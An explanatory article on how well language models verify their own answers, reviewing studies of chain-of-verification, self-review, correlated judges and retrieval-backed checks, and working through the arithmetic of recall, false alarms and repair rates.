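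When asked how confident they were, the models put the chance that their answers were right at 87% on average, close to the 83% that were right. But their confidence in individual answers was a less reliable guide to correctness than the share of their claims that passed the database check.

### Reasoning problems

Chain-of-verification did slightly better on problems that a model can work out. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested eight open models on 540 problems in maths, science and common sense. Each model checked its own solutions in two ways, by reviewing them directly and by using chain-of-verification with up to five questions.

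Verification questions raised recall from 55% to 59%, with a false-alarm rate of 11% for both methods. Those averages hide large differences between models. The last column shows how many more percentage points of accuracy a model gained from correcting its solutions when it used verification questions instead of direct review:

| Model | Recall: review | Recall: questions | False alarms: review | False alarms: questions | Extra accuracy from questions |
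|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 77% | 54% | 57% | 24% | +1.9 |
| Llama 8B | 59% | 76% | 23% | 32% | +1.3 |
| Llama 70B | 42% | 43% | 9% | 7% | +3.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 15% | 35% | 5% | 10% | −0.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 21% | 52% | 3% | 10% | +1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 43% | 46% | 5% | 8% | +3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85% | 79% | 11% | 9% | −3.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88% | 85% | 8% | 4% | +0.2 |

Verification questions led to better corrections than direct review on six of the eight models, but the improvement was larger than the margin of error only for Llama 70B and Qwen 32B. They led to clearly worse corrections on GPT-OSS 20B.

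The two GPT-OSS models are the best evidence that self-correction can work. With verification questions, the smaller one gained 15.9 points of accuracy over its first answers and the larger one 22.2. Some of that gain may come from the extra reasoning involved in checking. The researchers turned off the models' usual hidden reasoning when the models wrote their solutions, so that all the reasoning would be visible. First solutions averaged about 550 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the checking alone took between 10,000 and 14,000. The gain would probably be smaller for a model that already reasons at length.

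Whether correction improves accuracy also depends on how many of the first answers are right. Across all eight models, a version of the system that used direct review corrected 10.8% of the wrong answers and made 3.9% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, if 80 of 100 first answers were right, the system would correct about two answers and make about three wrong.

As in the 2023 experiments, the models did much better when they were told which solutions were wrong. Their accuracy then rose by 15 to 31 points. This setting is generous, because a model could try up to ten corrections and the answer key was used to decide when it should stop. Still, Samanta and colleagues found that larger models could often locate the first faulty step once they knew there was one, and that deciding whether a solution contained a mistake at all was harder.

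#### Checks that models make without prompting

Reasoning models also recheck their work without being asked. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label these rechecks in maths solutions by four open models. Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks only confirmed an earlier step.

The study doesn't report how many of the confirmed steps were wrong, so the 85% to 95% figure can't be read as the share of errors the rechecks missed. If nearly all of the confirmed steps were right, there were few errors to find. A recheck that corrects a mistake one time in ten could be well worth making.

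In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers built a system that compared each new recheck with similar past ones and told the model to move on if the past ones had rarely found a mistake. This shortened the solutions by up to 20.3% while accuracy stayed about the same, so the skipped rechecks can't have been catching many errors that mattered.

### Models accept their own mistakes

When the six models in the medical-image study by Jin and colleagues judged their own answers in a fresh context, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones.

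Each model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than those of the other models, so the models weren't just lenient in general. If a model accepted half of the others' wrong answers, it would accept about 70% of its own at the lowest of the six odds ratios, 2.32, and about 90% at the highest, 8.53.

The researchers also compared several ways of running the check. Averaging their results over the five sets of questions gives these approximate rates:

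| Check | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the answer is right | 27% | 16% |
| Answer again without seeing the first answer, then compare | 10% | 5% |
| Describe the relevant parts of the image, then judge the answer | 41% | 26% |
| MirageCheck | 60% | 38% |

Answering again in a fresh context caught the fewest errors, because the models usually repeated their mistakes.

MirageCheck, the researchers' own method, starts with the same second attempt but turns disagreements between the two answers into neutral questions. If the first answer places a shadow in the left lung and the second places it in the right, the question might be which side the shadow is on. The model answers from the image without seeing either earlier answer, and MirageCheck keeps the first answer only if the new observation supports it.

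MirageCheck more than doubled both recall and the false-alarm rate compared with simply asking whether the answer was right. It separated right from wrong answers somewhat better than the other checks, but much of its higher recall came from rejecting more answers, both right and wrong.

Repeatedly revising answers with an unreliable check can make them less accurate. When the models used the simple check to revise their answers over five rounds, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. They corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the answers that were wrong at the start, depending on the set of questions. With MirageCheck, the better check, accuracy stayed at about 41%.

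### Checking only the main point

A check can also miss an error because it covers only the most noticeable part of a claim. Suppose 12 of 100 patients on a drug had headaches in a trial, compared with 5 of 50 on a placebo. If a check covers only the number of patients, it would pass the claim "twelve patients on the drug had headaches, a lower rate than on the placebo." The number is right, but the comparison is false because 12% is higher than 10%.

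Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on claims like this, using clinical-trial reports, scientific tables and charts. The models had the evidence in front of them, so they weren't relying on memory or checking their own answers. Each set included ordinary false claims, which had one obvious detail changed, and subtler ones whose main point was supported but which failed on a less obvious relation. These are the percentages of claims about charts that four of the models rejected:

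| Model | Obviously false claims | Subtly false claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5 | 87.7 | 44.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.8 | 83.1 | 47.4 |
| o4-mini | 87.8 | 63.4 | 21.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.3 | 60.6 | 24.4 |

All eight models caught fewer of the subtle errors than of the more obvious ones, on all three kinds of evidence. In this table, the two models that caught the most also rejected nearly half of the true claims, so they caught more partly because they rejected more claims overall.

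When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash a clearer instruction, to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part of it, the model caught more false claims but also rejected more true ones. Asking it to list the parts first increased both effects.

Pointing out the relevant facts didn't consistently help either, but the models improved when the researchers also explained how those facts fitted together. In the headache example, that would mean giving the models the two rates, 12% and 10%, instead of just the four numbers.

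A verification question can miss the same kind of error. "How many patients on the drug had headaches?" would confirm the 12 without checking the false comparison. Checking a comparison between two things requires a question about each, and code or a calculator can then compare the answers.

### How many errors are persistent

Ganesh and colleagues asked 16 open models each question with 10 to 50 versions of the prompt and recorded how often the answer changed. Their results can be used to estimate how common persistent errors are.

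If a model never changes its answer to a question, it is either always right or always wrong. The share of questions it always gets right can't be higher than its average accuracy. That gives a minimum for the rest:

persistent errors ≥ 100% − accuracy − share of questions with changing answers

For the version of Llama 3 8B trained to follow instructions, the published figures give these results:

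| Questions | Accuracy | Answer changed | Persistent errors, at least | As a share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common myths) | 39.3% | 17.1% | 43.5% | 72% |
| Med-HALT (medical exams) | 34.6% | 31.0% | 34.4% | 53% |
| Wiki-FACTOR (Wikipedia passages) | 48.4% | 42.3% | 9.3% | 18% |

On TruthfulQA, at least two-thirds of every model's wrong answers were persistent. For example, the Llama model consistently chose Rosa Parks when asked who first refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement, but Claudette Colvin had refused nine months earlier. Parks's story appears far more often in print, so asking the model again is unlikely to produce the right name.

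These results don't give a general rate of persistent errors. TruthfulQA's questions are about popular misconceptions, and its prompts varied only in the order of the six example questions at the start. Rewording the questions might have changed more answers. On Med-HALT, where the researchers shuffled the answer options, the minimum for the base version of Llama 3 8B is only 19% of its wrong answers. The models are also small and old.

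The chemistry experiment suggests that persistent errors are less common when a model is guessing at obscure facts. Disagreement among a model's attempts caught 86% of the wrong formulas for rare compounds. Polat and colleagues had expected it to miss them, because a model might repeat the same made-up formula every time, but on average the most common formula made up only 21% of a model's attempts.

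Searching outside documents can correct a persistent error. Given a Wikipedia passage about a bar owner named Tarracino, a Llama model mostly chose the continuation saying that he retired in 1992. When researchers added a Wikipedia search, the model switched to the correct year, 1989, but only if the wording of the prompt led the search to the right page. A user who saw both years would at least know that one of them was wrong.

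### Why some self-checks work and others don't

A self-check can correct an answer only if the model can produce the right one. Chain-of-verification improved the lists of politicians because Llama 65B had learned many birthplaces that it did not use in its drafts.

Splitting the task into steps doesn't help a model check a molecular formula it never learned. Suppose a model gives a formula for lenacapavir, a recent drug, and the user wants to test it. The natural verification question is "What is the molecular formula of lenacapavir?", which is the question the user already asked.

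Formation energies are an intermediate case. When the researchers generated eight answers to each prompt and selected the best-ranked one, the error rate fell from 31% to 21%, compared with 24% when they checked answers against the database and corrected the flagged ones. Polat and colleagues explain that the models had seen many of these values but recalled them unreliably, so the right one often appeared among the eight. With an unfamiliar formula, all eight answers could be wrong in different ways. Their disagreement then shows that the answer is unreliable but doesn't help to correct it.

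Maths problems differ because a model can work out an answer it never learned. Extra attempts give it more chances to reason correctly, and the right answer tends to come up more often than any single wrong one. This is why taking the most common of nine answers helped GPT-3.5 so much. A second attempt at a medical image depends on the same limited ability to read the picture.

Before using chain-of-verification, it helps to check whether each verification question is easier to answer than the original request. If a question only repeats the request, looking up the fact is a better use of time.

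### Training models to check themselves

The experiments so far mostly used models not specially trained to check their own answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen models to do this. Each model solved maths problems, judged whether its solutions were right, and received a reward when its judgement matched the answer key. The training included equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model couldn't do well by accepting everything.

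The researchers then tested how accurately the models judged solutions written by a different model. For comparison, they trained other copies to solve problems in the usual way:

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to judge helped the smallest model most. For the largest, ordinary training in solving problems worked almost as well as training to judge. The models also became better at judging their own solutions, but this table covers another model's work, so it doesn't show whether training makes a model less likely to accept its own mistakes.

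Learning to judge also made the models better at solving problems. Averaged over six sets of maths problems, the largest model got 38.4% right after training to judge and 38.9% after training to solve. The version trained to judge used about a quarter as many tokens.

These results show that training can improve how well language models check their own work, at least in maths. However, the training depended on an answer key, and it taught the models to recognize faulty reasoning, which wouldn't give a model the formula of a compound it had never seen.

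## Deciding what to do with a flagged answer

Before deciding what to do about a flag or a pass, a user needs a rough idea of how likely the answer is to be wrong. That likelihood depends on the check and on how often the model makes mistakes.

### What a flag and a pass are worth

Suppose a user runs a check on 1,000 answers, and the check has a recall of 59% and a false-alarm rate of 15%. Both rates are assumptions, although the recall matches the average given in the previous section for chain-of-verification on reasoning problems. The table shows the results if 200 of the answers are wrong and if 20 are.

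| | 200 wrong answers | 20 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 118 | 12 |
| Right answers flagged | 120 | 147 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 118 of 238 (50%) | 12 of 159 (7%) |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 82 of 762 (10.8%) | 8 of 841 (1.0%) |

In the first case, half the flags are false alarms, and about one in nine unflagged answers is wrong. In the second, the check is just as good, but more than nine in ten flags are false alarms because there are many more right answers to flag by mistake.

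The same calculation works for any starting odds. A flag multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by recall divided by the false-alarm rate, here 59/15, or about 3.9. Odds of 1 to 4 become roughly even, and odds of 1 to 49 become about 1 to 12. A pass roughly halves the odds, multiplying them by 41/85.

Users rarely know how many of a model's answers are wrong, but they can estimate it from the share that the check flags. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that amounts to this:

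share wrong = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the first case, the check flags 23.8% of answers, so the estimated share of wrong answers is (23.8 − 15) / (59 − 15), or 20%. When errors are rare, a small mistake in the false-alarm rate can greatly distort the estimate. In the second case, a user who took the false-alarm rate to be 14% instead of 15% would estimate that 4.2% of answers were wrong, about twice the true figure.

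### Why a second check adds less than it seems

The check misses 41% of the wrong answers, or 82 of 200. If a second check had the same recall and its misses were unrelated to the first one's, about 17% (0.41 × 0.41), or 34 wrong answers, would get past both. But a model that accepts a mistake once tends to accept it again. If both checks missed the same answers, the second would catch nothing new and all 82 errors would remain.

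Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between:

both miss = m₁m₂ + c√(m₁(1 − m₁)) √(m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the shares of wrong answers that each check misses, and c is the correlation between their misses. In the study, 15 open models judged the same claims, and their verdicts were read both from their text and from their internal activity. With one way of reading the activity, the correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those values, the two checks in the example would both miss 51 of the 200 errors if the models came from the same family and 46 if they came from different families, so a second model from another family would catch only about five more.

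The experiment showed no reliable benefit from mixing model families. Pairs from different families accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, versus 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse. Accuracy is therefore a better reason to choose a second model than being from a different family.

Adding more checkers soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The number of independent votes that k correlated judges are worth is

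k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, though independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the errors are debatable. *SynthAVE* (2026) similarly found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. That panel still beat each of its members, but giving a model from the same family a new prompt added little.

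A majority vote can catch fewer mistakes than a single judge. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that a third of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges. If each judge independently has a 30% chance of catching a particular mistake, a majority of three catches it only 22% of the time.

Flagging an answer if it fails either of two checks avoids this problem but causes more false alarms. If the two checks' false alarms are independent, the number of right answers flagged in the first case rises from 120 to 222.

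### How many errors remain after repair

A flag improves an answer only if the correction that follows works. Polat and colleagues, who ran the chemistry experiment, give a formula for the share of answers still wrong afterwards:

e₁ = e₀(1 − r_d r_p) + (1 − e₀)φρ

- e₀ is the share of answers that are wrong at the start, and e₁ is the share after correction.
- r_d is the check's recall.
- r_p is the repair rate, the share of flagged wrong answers that the correction makes right.
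- φ is the false-alarm rate.
- ρ is the break rate, the share of flagged right answers that the correction makes wrong.

The first part of the formula counts wrong answers that stay wrong because the check missed them or the repair failed. The second part counts right answers that become wrong after a false alarm.

For molecular formulas, the initial error rate e₀ was 0.22, the detection rate r_d was 0.82 and the repair rate r_p was 0.97. Ignoring errors introduced by correction, the equation gives a final error rate of 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) = 0.045, or 4.5%, compared with about 4% observed. A close match is expected, because the full equation must hold exactly if every rate comes from the same answers. The equation is useful because it shows which rate limits the result. Here repair nearly always worked, so most of the remaining errors were ones the check had missed. Correction also introduced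 a few errors, breaking 6 formulas while fixing 86.

If a model's answers are all correct to begin with, correction can only do harm. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 each gave 35 physical constants correctly at first, but after correction Claude Sonnet 5 had one wrong and GPT-5.5 had two. These errors disappeared when the researchers replaced an outdated reference value in their checking program.

#### Repair without an outside fact

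Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, tested how much repair depends on new information. A Qwen model had to pick the one qualifying candidate from a small table with a missing value, which it could request. In 33 of 512 responses, it named a candidate without knowing whether the missing value ruled that choice out. Bronder returned to each of those 33 points and continued the conversation in three ways:

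| What the model received | Result |
|---|---|
| A value that ruled out its answer | It withdrew the answer in 33 of 33 cases |
| A value that supported its answer | It kept the answer in 33 of 33 cases |
| A reply of the same length with no value | It kept the unsupported answer in 33 of 33 cases |

The replies differed by a single character, so the new information caused the difference in results, and an extra turn to reconsider had no effect. The tasks were artificial, and a Gemma model given the same kind of task always requested the value, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is.

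For the 1,000 answers, we assume that a correction with a looked-up fact fixes 90% of flagged wrong answers and makes 5% of flagged right ones wrong. We assume that a rewrite without new information fixes 20% of the flagged wrong answers and makes 20% of the flagged right ones wrong.

| Action on flagged answers | 200 wrong at the start | 20 wrong at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 right, 200 wrong | 980 right, 20 wrong |
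| Rewrite without new information | 800 right, 200 wrong | 953 right, 47 wrong |
| Rewrite with a looked-up fact | 900 right, 100 wrong | 983 right, 17 wrong |
| Withhold | 680 right, 82 wrong, 238 withheld | 833 right, 8 wrong, 159 withheld |

With 200 wrong answers, the unaided rewrite fixes about 24 and makes 24 right answers wrong. With 20 wrong answers, it fixes two and makes 29 right answers wrong, more than doubling the number of errors. A user with no new information should therefore not ask a mostly reliable model to rewrite every flagged answer.

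### Choosing an action

A user should first decide whether the flagged claim matters to the answer. Polat and colleagues set 52 tasks, such as calculating the mass of a compound from its formula. Correcting intermediate claims didn't improve the final answers, whose accuracy went from 83% to 80%. Of 205 audited flags, 203 concerned claims that had no bearing on the answer. When the program also checked the final quantity, accuracy rose to 90%.

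**Letting the model rewrite the answer** is quick and keeps the answer complete. It makes sense when the model has new evidence or can work the answer out again, as in maths. However, the model may change more than the flagged claim. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) compares two editing programs that received the same evidence. One added 12.9 points to the score for how well the evidence supported the text, but fully preserved the original intent in only 16% of cases. The other added 8 points and preserved the intent in 90%.

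**Deleting the claim** works for details that the answer can do without, such as a birth date in a paragraph about a chemist's discoveries. It can't introduce a new false claim, but it removes every correct claim that the check flags by mistake. *FactCorrector* tells its model to remove even claims that the available evidence neither proves nor disproves, so a true claim disappears if the search missed its source.

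**Withholding the answer** is safer when a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer. With 200 wrong answers, withholding all the flagged ones removes 118 wrong answers and 120 right ones, so this is worthwhile if a wrong answer does slightly more harm than a right one does good. With 20 wrong answers, a wrong answer has to do about 12 times as much harm as a right one does good. Withholding only part of an answer often loses less useful information. If a document gives the place of an event but not the date, a system can report the place and mark the date as missing.

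**Looking up a flagged answer** can correct it if it is wrong and clear it if it is right. In the example, the user would find one error for every two look-ups if 200 answers were wrong, but only one for every 13 if 20 were. An important claim is worth looking up even if it passed the check, because passing only halves the odds that it is wrong.

The source has to support the exact claim. *VERGE* (2026) describes a system that looks for symptoms of bowel cancer in doctors' notes. When asked about abdominal pain, it answered yes and quoted a real sentence about rectal bleeding. Errors like this were much more common than invented quotes. Huang also warns that several retrieved pages may all come from one article, so their agreement adds no further support.

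**One option is to send the answer to a knowledgeable reviewer**, who can handle questions that a simple look-up can't settle, for example when sources conflict, the question is ambiguous or the answer requires professional judgement. Review is slow and expensive, so it is best reserved for answers with serious consequences. The reviewer should see the claim, the sources and the reason for the flag, but not the model's explanation until they have formed their own view. In the experiment with the fictional system Theta, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers. A reviewer who sees 13 flags for every real error may also stop taking flags seriously.

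### Joining verification questions to a search

In chain-of-verification, the system can answer its verification questions from retrieved documents instead of the model's memory. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that search for evidence, describes versions that also add citations to the revised answer. Checking a finished draft this way roughly doubles the time an answer takes. The system can't correct a claim if the right document is missing, and it may attach irrelevant evidence just because its instructions require a citation.

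*VeriSim* (2026) offers a useful comparison of checking with and without a search. Its researchers had a language model play a patient, and counted responses in which it invented symptoms that didn't belong to the patient's diagnosis:

| Check | Responses with invented symptoms |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
| A prompt asking the model to verify | 17.8% |
| Verification with a search of a medical database | 6.7% |

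The same base model played the patient and did the checking, so the improvement from 17.8% to 6.7% came from the search rather than from a better model. On 200 claims labelled by experts, the check had 90% recall and 93% precision. About 40% of those claims were invented. If only 5% had been, precision would have been about 51% at the same recall and false-alarm rate.

A September 2026 paper combines the two methods more closely. Joseph (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describes CoVe-RAG+, a system for engineering documents first presented at a conference in August 2025. It answers each verification question from retrieved documents and gives the answer a confidence score. If the score is too low, it searches again, and it flags claims that it still can't verify. These are the published results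 on engineering questions:

| Method | FActScore |
|---|---|
| Chain-of-verification | 55.9 |
| Search alone | 60.8 |
| CoVe-RAG+ | 71.4 |

The paper claims a 28% improvement over both other methods, but 28% is the gain over chain-of-verification. The gain over search alone is 17%.

A more serious problem is that all three scores are identical to those Dhuliawala and colleagues published in 2023 for the draft, joint, and factor-and-revise versions of Llama 65B's biographies. Joseph's study used different models and material, so three exact matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Until someone reproduces the scores, they shouldn't count as evidence that the combination works.

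Five engineers rated a sample of 100 answers and gave CoVe-RAG+ an average of 4.6 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.8 for chain-of-verification. Joseph lists three limits: the system takes extra computing time, depends on up-to-date sources and has not been tested outside engineering. Some of its errors came from outdated standards documents.

How well a search works also depends on what the user is looking for. Polat and colleagues built a program that looked up compounds and crystals by name. It got the correct formula for all 141 compounds, but found an entry for only 27 of 127 crystals, and seven of those entries gave the wrong structure. One reason is that several crystals can share a chemical formula, and the program picked the most stable one rather than the one in the question.

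Looking up only flagged claims saves work. The chemistry system made 17 look-ups per 100 answers instead of 100. But a wrong answer that the check doesn't flag never gets looked up.

### Measuring a check on your own material

Published rates may not apply to a user's own questions, so it helps to measure a check on them before relying on it. Iyengar's results support this. Using a small labelled trial to split a computing budget between producing answers and checking them came within 0.8 percentage points of the best split, while every fixed rule of thumb lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

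1. Collect recent answers to real questions and run the check on all of them.
2. Draw a random sample from the flagged answers and another from the unflagged ones.
3. Hide the flags and the model's explanations, and shuffle the two samples together.
4. Have someone who knows the subject mark each answer right or wrong against outside sources. Have a second person mark some of the same answers, to see how often they agree.
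5. Restore the flags, and calculate recall and the false-alarm rate separately for each type of claim, such as dates, quantities and references.
6. If the system also corrects answers, count how many it fixes and how many it breaks.
7. Repeat the measurement whenever the model, the prompt or the check changes.

Hiding the flags matters because people look harder for mistakes in answers they know a check has flagged. They would find more errors in those answers and overlook some in the rest, which would make the check look better than it is.

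The user has to scale the results from the two samples up to the full set. Suppose the check flags 238 of 1,000 answers, and the user labels 100 flagged and 100 unflagged ones. If 50 of the flagged answers and 11 of the unflagged ones are wrong, the full set contains about 119 flagged errors and 84 unflagged ones, for a recall of 59%. Most of the uncertainty in that figure comes from having found only 11 errors in the unflagged sample. Given sampling error, the true share of errors among unflagged answers could be anywhere from about 5% to 17%, which would put recall between 76% and 48%. Labelling more unflagged answers narrows that range fastest.

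Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten right and ten wrong answers, then using it to decide which group needs more labels. In one of their examples, a check with a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10% needed about 200 labelled answers to estimate a model's accuracy to within a range of 10 percentage points. A user who wants separate rates for several types of claim needs a large enough sample of each type.

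Separate rates for each subject are worth measuring because a check can work well on one subject and badly on another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the model Gemma 4 31B judge exam answers by two other models. The table gives Gemma's recall minus its false-alarm rate, in percentage points. A check that flags answers at random scores 0.

| Answers written by | Maths | Biology |
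|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 64 | 18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67 | 53 |

In biology, the check was much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large, a judge from another developer, showed the same pattern, so favouritism within the Gemma family doesn't explain it. Fiedler also found that using one model's rates to correct another's scores could make the better model look like the worse one.

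A new model can make old measurements useless, even if it is more accurate. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that wrote answers with 15 that checked them. Wrong answers from stronger models passed more often because those models tended to carry an early mistake through consistently, while weaker models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to reject.

A change in formatting can weaken a check even more. When Polat and colleagues ran their database check on Claude Haiku 4.5, half of the model's molecular formulas were wrong, but the check caught almost none of the errors. The model had written the numbers as subscripts, which the checking program couldn't read.
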